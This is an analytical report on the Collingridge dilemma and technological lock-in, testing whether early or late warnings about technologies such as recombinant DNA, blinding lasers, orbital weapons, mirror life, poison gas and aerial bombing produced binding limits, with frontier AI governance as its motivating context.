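# Do early warnings about a technology produce more limits than late ones? The Collingridge dilemma and frontier AI

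## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and what makes a technology hard to change?

The Collingridge dilemma is that people can control a technology while it is new but do not yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, control is slow and expensive. The dilemma raises the question of whether warnings lead to limits more often if they come before a technology has an industry, users and military customers, and history can help to answer it. The answer bears on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, because calls to limit AI are multiplying while its industry and user base grow.

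### The dilemma as Collingridge stated it

David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University in England, set out the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, when it is easier to control, people cannot know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

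*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper on AI regulation, quotes a stronger version of Collingridge's claim about knowledge: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Taken literally, this rules out correct early warnings. The milder wording, about what would "warrant" control, allows them. Someone may foresee a harm and say so publicly, yet lack evidence strong enough to justify a rule against people who expect to gain from the technology, because too few people have used it. A comparison of early and late warnings has to use the milder version.

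Writers on AI policy now often restate the argument. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on the global governance of AI, describes early action as easy but uncertain, while delay makes the risks clearer but harder to address. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the dilemma with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. A parliament that could pass laws quickly enough would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because in a technology's early years it would not know which laws to pass.

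The dilemma is much better known than the rest of Collingridge's thought. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a review of his whole body of work, Genus and Stirling (2018) found that scholars of responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the arguments around it. Those arguments include remedies, since Collingridge thought that people could design and manage technologies to keep them changeable. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) call him a critic of his own dilemma and question the assumptions about time, knowledge and power behind it.

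### Entrenchment and the other obstacles to control

Collingridge calls the condition behind the control half of the dilemma entrenchment. A technology is entrenched when so many other things depend on it that changing or removing it is expensive and slow. *Momentum*, an essay on the concept in technology studies, lists what air travel needs besides planes, including airports that fit them, pilots and mechanics with the right training, and strategies for sharing airspace. Each of these exists because of the aeroplane and would lose much of its value without it. Anyone who wanted to cut flying sharply would also have to deal with the effects on airports and mechanics.

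Collingridge measured this by what he called control cost, the cost of applying a remedy once a decision has proved mistaken. Corrigibility, in his sense, is how easily people can discover that a decision about a technology was wrong and reverse it. Controllability is the broader question of how effectively, cheaply and quickly a society can redirect the technology's whole course. Replacing a faulty aircraft door is a matter of corrigibility and can be done within weeks, while moving a continent's short flights onto railways is a matter of controllability and would take decades.

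A technology can remain entrenched despite good evidence of its harms. In *Understanding Carbon Lock-in*, Unruh describes fossil-fuel systems that persist even though people know they damage the environment and remedies with little or no net cost appear to exist. He adds that governments often make the problem worse by subsidising fossil fuels.

Entrenchment is the best-known obstacle to changing a technology. Genus and Stirling point to several others in Collingridge's books, some of which have little to do with the technology's age.

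Scale is one thing that makes a technology hard to change. Collingridge applied four indicators (lead time, unit size, capital intensity and dependence on specialised infrastructure) to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. A power station that takes ten years to build provides no operating experience during that time, so its mistakes surface late. Large units are few, which leaves little chance to try something different in the next one. When a project is capital-intensive, most of the money is spent before anybody learns whether the project was a good idea, and the special infrastructure around it may serve no other purpose. These features can make the technology cheap to run if the original decision was right, but if it was wrong, society is slow to respond and controlling the technology is expensive.

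In the "hedging circle", electricity planners forecast high growth in demand because they treat a shortage as the error to avoid. Their system offers few options besides large central power stations, so they build more of those. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, and demand rises to the forecast level. The forecast then looks sound, so the planners repeat the process. Each time, another large station looks safer than energy efficiency or small local generation, although the added supply produced part of the demand that justified it.

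Competition between firms, states or regional blocs also narrows the options. Once rivals share a vision of the future centred on a certain technology, they compete to perfect that technology, stop exploring alternatives and become less capable of self-criticism.

Experts can also make a technology hard to change, through what Collingridge called dogmatism. He thought that scientific advisers to large organisations and governments tended to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the narrow needs of whoever commissioned them. Unequal funding gives one side of a dispute more expertise than the other, and secrecy rules shield key facts from criticism. A single authority can also dominate a field. His example was Kehoe, the leading scientist on environmental lead (then a common additive in petrol) in the 1930s, whose findings fixed a threshold for safe exposure that turned out to be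 wrong.

Entrenchment grows as a technology ages, but other sources of rigidity can be present from the start. Long lead times and large units are part of a design from its first day, and competition or dogmatism can set in before the technology has any customers. A nuclear programme is already rigid while its first reactor is being built. So even on Collingridge's own account, a young technology isn't necessarily easy to change and may already have a high control cost.

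### Lock-in: Arthur's model

A technology can also become entrenched without anybody planning or defending it. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how with a small model, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in the widely cited *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). A leading technology is locked in once each new adopter picks it because others already have.

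Suppose that two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Newcomers arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose one technology and keep it. Before anyone has adopted either, half of the newcomers, the A-lovers, value A at 10 and B at 7. The other half, the B-lovers, value A at 7 and B at 10. Each person who adopts a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone who chooses later, perhaps because engineers learn from use, or because a standard is more useful when more people share it. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B.

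| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| To an A-lover | 10 + *a* | 7 + *b* |
| To a B-lover | 7 + *a* | 10 + *b* |

At first people follow their tastes. If A is one adopter ahead, a B-lover gets 8 from A and 10 from B (leaving aside whatever adopters the two have in common), and she still takes B. At a lead of 3 she gets 10 from either, and tosses a coin, which is how *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online derivation, settles ties. At a lead of 4 she gets 11 from A and 10 from B. She takes A against her own taste, which lengthens the lead, and so does every B-lover after her. In general, A locks in once

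*a* − *b* > (B-lovers' value for B − their value for A) ÷ (value that each adopter adds)

which here is (10 − 7) ÷ 1 = 3. B locks in by the same rule in the other direction.

This happens quickly. In the example, one technology gains a lead of 4 after twelve adopters on average. Nobody can predict which one, since the two start out equal and differ only in the order in which their adopters arrive. Early accidents also matter a great deal, because a technology that gets one adopter ahead has a 65% chance of taking the whole market, and one that gets two ahead has an 80% chance.

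If a government then discovers that A is harmful and taxes it, the tax has to exceed A's lead minus 3 to make the next B-lover choose B. It has to exceed A's lead plus 3 to make the A-lovers choose B as well.

| A's lead | Tax that wins back B-lovers: more than | Tax that moves everyone to B: more than |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 40 | 37 | 43 |

The tax needed to control the technology rises one for one with its lead, though the harm may be the same in every row. At a lead of 40, a tax of 30 does not shift market share at all. Arthur concluded that marginal taxes and subsidies become ineffective after lock-in, and that a government trying to keep both technologies alive has little room for error, because a small subsidy does not revive the loser and a large one drives out the winner. In the example, a fixed tax of 40 at a lead of 40 puts the rivals level again, and the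 market then tips to one side or the other after another dozen adopters on average.

How long a technology stays easy to change depends on how much each adopter adds to its value for later adopters. If that amount falls from 1 to 0.1, A must lead by more than 30 adopters before lock-in, which takes about 920 adopters on average instead of twelve. The tax needed to win back B-lovers when A leads by 40 falls from 37 to 1. A regulator can therefore better judge how much time is left from how strongly users depend on one another than from how many years have passed since the invention.

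Some technologies never lock in. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because the good dam sites go first. Arthur found that rivals share the market for such technologies and that small taxes always have some effect. The same can happen when the gains from adoption eventually run out. His simplest model also leaves out owners who could set prices to win the market and buyers who might wait. His best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged its letters in 1873 to stop the keys of his typewriter from jamming. Employers then bought it, typists learned it and teachers taught it. Arthur called it manifestly inefficient for modern touch-typing, but other economists reject the claim that markets got stuck with an inferior product.

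The larger gap here is that a state can do more than tax a technology. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, ran simulations in which even changing the strength of the adoption effect by several orders of magnitude seldom undid a lock-in. They argued that breaking out takes a third force besides the market and the technology, and that political decisions can be that force. A ban is one such decision, and it removes A as a choice however large its lead. But they also noted that politics, like markets, can fuse with a technology and lock it into the apparatus of the state. The state would then depend on the technology it would have to ban.

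### Markers, warnings and limits

Three markers of entrenchment follow fairly directly from this. The first is a large industry, with sunk capital and with workers and experts whose living depends on the technology. The second is mass use, because, as in Arthur's account, each adopter makes it harder for the next person to refuse. The third is military dependence, which makes the state dependent too and adds rivalry between states as a reason to keep the technology.

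A marker is firmly present when the group it concerns would suffer serious loss if the technology disappeared. A few workshops selling prototypes do not count as a large industry. A defence ministry depends on a technology once its forces have planned, trained and bought equipment on the assumption that they will have it, not while it is only paying for research.

An early warning is a public or official warning given when none of the three markers is firmly present, and a late warning is one given when at least one is. A scientist's private misgivings count as neither. A limit is a binding rule that stops or restricts the development, production or use of a technology. This report counts voluntary pledges separately, including a pause that researchers agree among themselves, because nobody can enforce them and they may be easiest to make when little is at stake.

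Coding a historical case means recording the date of the warning, the state of each marker on that date, any limit that followed, and whether that limit held. A limit held if the people under it kept to it and no government repealed it or let it lapse. If a technology attracted several warnings, each gets its own entry, so one technology can supply both early and late cases.

Two judgments can affect the result. The first is whether the warning led to the limit or merely preceded it. Showing that it led to the limit takes some evidence that the rule-makers knew of the warning and acted on it. The second is how broadly to define the technology. A 1960 warning about supersonic airliners is early if the technology is the supersonic airliner, but late if it is the aeroplane. No rule settles this for every case. The sensible approach is to define the technology as whatever the warning asked people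 to limit, and to note when a broader or narrower definition would change the coding.

### What the dilemma predicts

Collingridge argued that an early warning about a technology meets weak resistance, because few people have anything to lose, but also rests on weak evidence. By the time the evidence is strong, the resistance is strong too. If a limit requires the evidence to outweigh the resistance, we cannot tell from the dilemma alone whether early or late warnings should succeed more often, because evidence and resistance grow together.

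The historical count is therefore informative. If early warnings have led to limits more often, resistance was probably the greater obstacle, and acting on thin evidence was less difficult politically than Collingridge's account suggests. If late warnings have led to limits more often, governments mostly wait for proof and then find a way to cover the cost of change. A roughly equal record would be consistent with the dilemma, but equally consistent with timing making no difference.

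The balance also depends on whether evidence of harm or the industry grows faster. When harm appears in the first trials, strong evidence can arrive before there is any industry to resist limits, and the dilemma is mild. It is most severe when a technology spreads within a few years and does damage that takes decades to appear.

Early limits are also likely to be sweeping and easy to impose, since a total ban disrupts little when nobody uses the technology. Some will probably be mistaken, forbidding something harmless or missing the real danger. Late limits are likely to be better targeted but slower, with exemptions and phase-out periods for those who depend on the technology.

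The reasons why warnings failed are a more direct test of Collingridge's claim than how often they succeeded. If he was right, officials who rejected early warnings should mostly have called them unproven, and officials who rejected late ones should mostly have called the remedy too expensive. An early warning that failed because powerful people already had too much at stake would count against him, or at least against using a technology's age to measure how entrenched it is. Late cases are harder to interpret because industries with much to lose have every reason to keep disputing the evidence long after it is strong, and a regulator who relies on their experts may sincerely believe that the harm is still in doubt.

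## Which early warnings led to limits?

Three times in the twentieth century, binding rules followed a warning made before any of the three markers was firmly present. The warnings concerned recombinant DNA, blinding lasers, and weapons of mass destruction stationed in orbit or on the seabed. A fourth early warning, about mirror life, dates from December 2024, and its outcome is still open. Because the first three cases are all successes, they cannot show how often early warnings succeed, but they show how limits came about and how much they covered.

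### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a virologist, asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a simple way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. This recombinant DNA method made experiments like Berg's possible in many laboratories.

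In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, to set up a committee to write rules. They admitted that they were judging a potential risk that hardly anyone had measured.

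At that point, no company sold anything made with the method, the public did not use it, and no army had planned around it. The moratorium was voluntary and lasted about seven months. Berg later said that laboratories around the world observed it.

In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for it, now wanted to end it without new rules. On the last evening, lawyers explained that a laboratory whose bacteria infected its staff could face heavy damages. Most participants then agreed to let research resume under containment that matched the risk of each experiment, and to keep a few experiments off limits.

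The NIH committee first met the day after the conference and issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary bench to a sealed laboratory, and three levels of biological containment, which used bacteria weakened so that they could not live outside the laboratory. At the middle biological level, no more than one cell in 100 million was to survive in nature. The guidelines also prohibited six kinds of experiment, including copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens and deliberately releasing altered organisms. Institutions that broke the rules could lose their NIH money, so the guidelines limited anyone who depended on it. They are clearly linked to the warning, because the letter had asked for such a committee.

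Several things made these researchers easy to restrain. There were few of them, they knew one another, and they relied on a few materials that colleagues shared. The people asking for the delay would also have to wait, so nobody could accuse them of trying to hold back a rival. They could work on something else in the meantime, and most of them needed the same funder, which could enforce rules without a new law or an inspection agency.

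The same arrangement determined whom the limit covered. Companies that took no federal money were free to ignore the guidelines, and Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the method, had opened two months before they appeared. More than a dozen bills in Congress would have extended the rules to industry, but none passed, and many scientists who had supported the moratorium lobbied against them. Some governments went further: Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city in 1977, and Britain made notification a legal duty in 1978. None of these rules covered the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which was then starting to use genetic engineering to make pathogens resistant to antibiotics. The organisers of Asilomar had left weapons, and the ethics of altering human genes, off the agenda.

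NIH relaxed the rules in steps from 1978. By the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments and replaced the outright prohibitions with prior review. Evidence supported these changes. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not be turned into an epidemic germ. NIH researchers then put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria infected the mice far less readily than the virus itself did. The guidelines still exist, but the original prohibitions lasted only about six years, so the limits held only in part.

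An inexpensive, reversible rule allowed time for experiments, and officials changed it when the results came in, which is what Collingridge meant by corrigibility. But the biotechnology industry was growing in the same years and had its own reasons to want looser rules, so the timing alone does not show how much of the change came from the evidence and how much from commercial interest.

### Blinding lasers

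A laser needs little power to destroy a retina, because the eye's lens concentrates the beam. A soldier could therefore carry a laser that could blind people from a kilometre or more away, with no prospect of treatment. Sweden and Switzerland raised the danger at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross brought experts together from 1989 and then campaigned for a ban, and Human Rights Watch joined the campaign.

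In 1986 no army depended on lasers designed to blind, no industry made them in quantity, and the public had no use for them. Armies did depend on other lasers to measure the distance to targets and guide bombs, so the warning was early only if the technology is defined as the blinding laser. By 1995 a warning would barely have counted as early. Human Rights Watch counted about ten American programmes for lasers that could damage eyes or sensors, including one for a laser that fitted on an infantry rifle, and a Chinese state company was marketing a portable laser as able to injure enemy eyes.

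The US Department of Defense had resisted a ban, but under pressure from members of Congress it renounced lasers specifically designed to blind permanently in September 1995. On 13 October a conference in Vienna adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as an addition to an existing treaty on inhumane weapons. The US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser the same month, and the protocol came into force in 1998. In *Regulating new tools of warfare*, the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares calls the protocol a major exception because most weapons bans followed demonstrated harm in war. Citing the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, the group adds that negotiators focused on the unnecessary suffering of combatants. Doctors already knew how lasers injure eyes, so negotiators could make this argument without a record of casualties.

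The protocol is narrow. States may not use laser weapons specifically designed, as their only combat function or one of several, to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses, and they may not transfer such weapons to anyone. It does not forbid developing, making or storing them. It also allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, lasers that attack cameras and sights, and accidental blinding by a laser with another military purpose. A weapon built to burn out a tank's optics is therefore lawful, even though it may blind a gunner looking through them.

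Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, judged that the ban had "worked remarkably well to date". No state is known to have fielded the banned weapon on any scale. But this record is weaker evidence of the rule's strength than it seems, because an army has many other ways to stop an enemy gunner.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, had cited the protocol as proof that states will ban a weapon in advance. In a 2015 essay, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that it was a poor precedent. Permanently blinding lasers did little that other weapons could not do, and negotiators could define them in a sentence without restricting the lasers that armies valued. Autonomous weapons offer speed and reach that other systems lack, they are hard to define, and many states already use weapons with some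 autonomy. In her wider work on weapons bans, as Scharre and Lamberth summarise it, Crootof lists eight factors in a ban's success and considers a weapon's effectiveness arguably the most important.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic had argued the opposite that same month. They said that governments in the 1990s had also claimed that existing law was enough and that a ban would hamper useful technology, and that negotiators responded by banning one kind of weapon rather than a whole field. Project Ploughshares notes that negotiations can lower a weapon's perceived military value, and that many states now reject landmines and cluster bombs they once considered indispensable. Scharre and Lamberth also think it is too simple to say that states never ban a weapon with military value, although they find that most successful bans concern weapons that are not particularly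 effective.

The reply shows that a useful weapon can be banned, but it does not make the protocol a precedent for banning one early. Landmines lost their legitimacy after decades of visible injuries to civilians, and an early warning lacks that kind of evidence. Crootof's inference therefore seems right for early warnings. In 1995 the armies gave up an option they could do without, and their restraint does not show what they would do about a weapon that might decide a war.

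### Weapons in orbit and on the seabed

In September 1960, three years after the first satellite, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that no country should put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. This warning was early because orbital bombs did not exist. A warning about nuclear warheads or long-range missiles would have been late, since both already had an industry and armed forces that depended on them.

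Both superpowers had tested parts of what an orbital weapon would need by launching satellites and exploding nuclear devices at high altitude. In July 1962 the United States set off a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The radiation damaged several satellites, and the electromagnetic pulse put out street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. The two governments then banned nuclear tests in space in August 1963 and supported a General Assembly resolution against orbital weapons that October. The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967, made that ban on orbital weapons binding.

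Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, installing them on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or stationing them in space in any other way. States may still send missiles through space, keep spy satellites there, and put conventional weapons in orbit.

The superpowers gave up little by agreeing not to put bombs in orbit. An orbiting bomb passes over its target only at certain times, needs a rocket firing to bring it down, and may fall in the wrong place if something fails. A missile in a silo is cheaper and more accurate, stays under its owner's control, and can reach the other side of the world in about half an hour. The ban also saved each government the cost of matching the other. Scharre and Lamberth include space-based weapons of mass destruction among the weapons that states have tried to regulate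 because they could make a crisis less stable.

From the mid-1960s, the Soviet Union tested the nearest substitute for an orbital nuclear weapon, a missile that entered low orbit and braked before completing a full circuit, so that it could approach the United States from an unexpected direction. The US government decided that this did not break the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, since the weapon never made a full orbit and the test missiles carried no warhead. The Soviet Union deployed the system in 1969 and retired it by 1983. No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon into orbit since 1967. In 2024, however, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied this and vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

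An early warning also preceded limits on seabed weapons. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that the ocean floor could become the site of an arms race. Navies had exploded nuclear devices under water, and American planners had studied putting missiles in capsules on the ocean floor, but no state had placed missiles there. The Soviet Union proposed to ban all military use of the seabed. The United States refused because it relied on lines of underwater microphones to track Soviet submarines. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 therefore covers only nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction, and installations designed for them, and only beyond twelve miles from the coast.

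The Seabed Treaty allowed microphones and missile submarines because a navy depended on them. Submarines can move and hide, so governments had little use for the launchers it banned, which would sit on the ocean floor where an enemy could find them. The treaty has held, but France never joined, and no government has badly wanted to break it.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids, and mirror life would use the opposite form of every such molecule. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* confirms that nobody has reported a mirror organism that can reproduce. It explains that evolution could not produce one because all these molecules would have to reverse at once. Scientists might be able to make one in a laboratory.

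The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* traces the warning about mirror organisms to 1992, when a group writing in *Science* warned that they would have a built-in immunity to attack from normal life. Major funders later treated building mirror cells as an interesting challenge. No industry or army opposed the 1992 warning, yet it led to no limits for more than thirty years, probably because so few people thought that anyone could build a mirror organism.

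The warning that governments noticed came in December 2024, when Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, a short article in *Science* accompanied by a 299-page technical report. The 38 signatories, most of whom were sceptical at first, included Nobel laureates, immunologists, ecologists and researchers who had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

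Adamala and colleagues inferred the risks of mirror bacteria, which do not exist, from known biology. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that set off an immune response. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply unchecked after entering the body through an ordinary wound. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect them, and most natural antibiotics would probably fail. They would also have food, since common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. The group could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They did not trust engineered safeguards either, because once somebody had built a safe version, others could remove its safeguards fairly easily.

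They judged that making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would require large investments. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) estimated that a concerted effort with $500 million to $1 billion might shorten that time, perhaps with help from AI. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, supported caution but said in Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts* that he did not expect a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. Since then, researchers at the University of Minnesota have assembled a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that copied its genome and divided for a few generations. The same methods might one day work with mirror parts.

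All three markers are absent. In October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody trying to make mirror bacteria. However, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), reports that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell.

The 2024 signatories wanted rules against research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, not only against the finished organism, and they wanted funders to refuse to pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA. They asked for no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which can make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

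Responses so far consist mostly of advice and pledges. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note summarising a British expert roundtable in January 2025, separates mirror molecules from anything that can replicate. The UK government also suggested that a rule could cap the length of mirror DNA, so that chemists could make short strands for medicine but not a genome. Scientists discussed limits at Asilomar and in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and several American funders announced that they would not pay for the creation of mirror life. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the secretary-general, called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to set red lines. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and called for a precautionary global moratorium, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a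 Straits Times commentary by the hosts of a September 2026 conference in Singapore. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace convened a working group, with co-chairs from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China, which is preparing recommendations.

The only binding rule among these steps is a U.S. policy. On 20 July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in that category. Researchers who fail to report such work can lose their grants and be ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November 2026.

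Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, the policy still allows companies and foundations to do the work with their own money, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research would take new legislation. Universities with federal grants must report privately funded projects of this kind once a year, but the reporting rule does not prohibit the projects. Purely computational design of new organisms stays legal unless it involves a country or institution on an American list of concern. The footnote mentions mirror organisms but not the mirror genome or protein set that Adamala and colleagues also wanted to stop. There is no binding international ban.

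Critics dispute whether the effort is worth making. *Mirror Life*, a sceptical blog essay, places the warning in a series of alarms, beginning with recombinant DNA, about technologies that brought benefits without the feared disasters. But the recombinant DNA rules also allowed researchers to find out safely that the fears were exaggerated. Mirror bacteria can't be tested this way, because researchers would have to make one to find out whether it would spread. Kalra and colleagues add that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, which would rule out learning by trial and correction.

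GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, quotes a different criticism on its website, which describes the warning as a way to look tough on biosafety without giving anything up while riskier virus research continues. Limits would indeed give up little now, and Cuéllar and colleagues present this as the reason to act now. They would give up more if mirror bacteria turned out to be useful. Adamala and colleagues say that chemists can make the valuable mirror molecules by other means. But according to the UK government's note, chemistry cannot yet make some promising ones at scale, and scalable production is a key motive for wanting mirror organisms. Resistance to future limits will depend a good deal on whether chemistry can meet that need.

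### What the four cases share

In all four cases, the limit covered something almost nobody would miss and allowed related uses that people valued. Armies kept their laser rangefinders, the superpowers kept missiles and submarines, and chemists can still make mirror drugs. Most recombinant DNA research resumed within a year or two. Each ban was sweeping within its scope, as one would expect of an early limit, but the scope was narrow. Where a military use already existed, as with lasers and underwater microphones, negotiators exempted it.

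The people whom a limit would restrict usually supported it. Biologists asked for restrictions on their own experiments in 1974 and again in 2024, and the superpowers wrote the space and seabed treaties to limit themselves. Blinding lasers are the partial exception. The campaign against them came from outside the armed forces, and the Pentagon resisted it but gave way before its forces had come to rely on the weapon.

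In all four cases, governments acted with little proof of harm. That counts against the idea that ignorance is the main obstacle to early control, at least where control requires little sacrifice. Recombinant DNA is the only one of the four that became a large industry, and the only one whose limits governments have substantially loosened.

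## Which early warnings failed or sped the technology up?

Early warnings about poison gas and aerial bombing led to binding rules that failed by the first year of the First World War. Early warnings about the atomic and hydrogen bombs did not stop either weapon, and one warning helped start the programme that built the atomic bomb. None of these weapons had an industry, users or an army that relied on it when the first warnings came, so a technology's age cannot explain why these warnings were less effective than those about orbital bombs and blinding lasers.

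### Gas shells

In 1899 the Russian government brought 26 states together for a peace conference at The Hague and proposed banning shells that spread poison gas. No army had such shells yet. The parties to the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross).

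This wording left several gaps. It covered projectiles but no other way of releasing gas, and the words "sole object" allowed shells that also had another purpose. The declaration applied only in wars between its parties, and it lapsed once any other state joined the fighting. The United States did not join. According to The Trench, a website on the history of chemical weapons, its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that future weapons might prove decisive without causing needless suffering. But the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles* shows that Germany and France ratified in 1900 and Britain joined in 1907, so the declaration bound the main armies on the Western Front when war began.

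French soldiers threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, to no effect. In October the German army fired 3,000 shells at British troops. The shells held shrapnel as well as a chemical irritant, so gas was not their sole object, and they also had no effect. The following January, Germany fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions, but they failed because the gas liquefied in the cold. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The cloud killed or injured some 6,000 French troops. Germany's dye makers already produced chlorine in bulk, so the army did not have to wait for a new industry.

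When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the declaration banned only gas delivered by projectile. Scharre and Lamberth call this technically correct but clearly against the spirit of the ban, and they note that Germany had already fired gas shells twice. In May 1915 a British minister, Harold Tennant, conceded the point about wording in Parliament but said the ban was obviously aimed at the spreading of gas by any means (Hansard, 1915). Four months later the British army released chlorine from cylinders at Loos, and both sides were soon firing gas shells openly.

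Tighter wording would have removed Germany's excuse but probably not have prevented the attack. Scharre and Lamberth explain that by the spring of 1915 all sides were desperate to break the stalemate, and none knew how little gas would achieve. The German government also feared that France would use gas first, perhaps partly because American newspapers had wrongly reported a French gas shell. By the end of the war the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

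Uncertainty about a new weapon's value can make a pre-emptive ban easier to agree, Scharre writes in an excerpt reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Uncertainty about gas had that effect in 1899, but in 1915 it made gas worth trying, because a general in a deadlocked war could still hope that it would win the war.

### Bombs from balloons

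At the same conference the Russian government proposed a permanent ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons or by similar means. General den Beer Poortugael, the Dutch delegate, supported it and predicted that armies would one day drop gas on troops from the air.

Most delegates were less interested in the question. *Aerial Bombardment* (Royse, 1928) concludes from the conference records that the powers accepted the ban because balloons were useless as bombers. A free balloon drifts with the wind and cannot be steered. When the Austrian army sent small unmanned balloons with bombs towards Venice in 1849, most accounts say that the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines. Russia's own experiments with steerable airships had failed while others were succeeding, which in Royse's view helps to explain why it wanted a ban.

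The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, objected to permanently banning weapons of which the conference had no experience. He suggested a five-year ban instead, and the conference agreed unanimously. His government had just given the inventor Samuel Langley $50,000 to build a flying machine that could carry a man, and Royse thinks such experiments probably did much to prompt the amendment. France and Germany were working on airships. The ban would last about as long as the three powers expected to need to build the weapons they were giving up.

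Royse says the ban expired in 1904, while lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, a note on a Swedish legal website, gives the date as 4 September 1905. Nobody bombed from the air while the ban was in force, but Royse doesn't credit the ban, because the only balloons used in wars during those years were too clumsy for bombing.

When a second conference met at The Hague in 1907, two great powers already had airships in their forces. The proposal to renew the ban was therefore a late warning, although it was almost the same as the 1899 proposal. Papers Past's *The Peace Convention*, a New Zealand newspaper report from that August, records that thirty states supported renewal in committee, five, including France and Russia, opposed it, and nine abstained. Germany made its support conditional on unanimity, which a German legal scholar later called a polite refusal.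 Most of the smaller states voted in favour, as did Britain, whose navy could not stop an airship.

The 1907 conference renewed the ban until the close of a third peace conference. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) lists Britain and the United States as the only great powers to ratify it. The third conference never met, so the ban is still formally in force among the states that joined.

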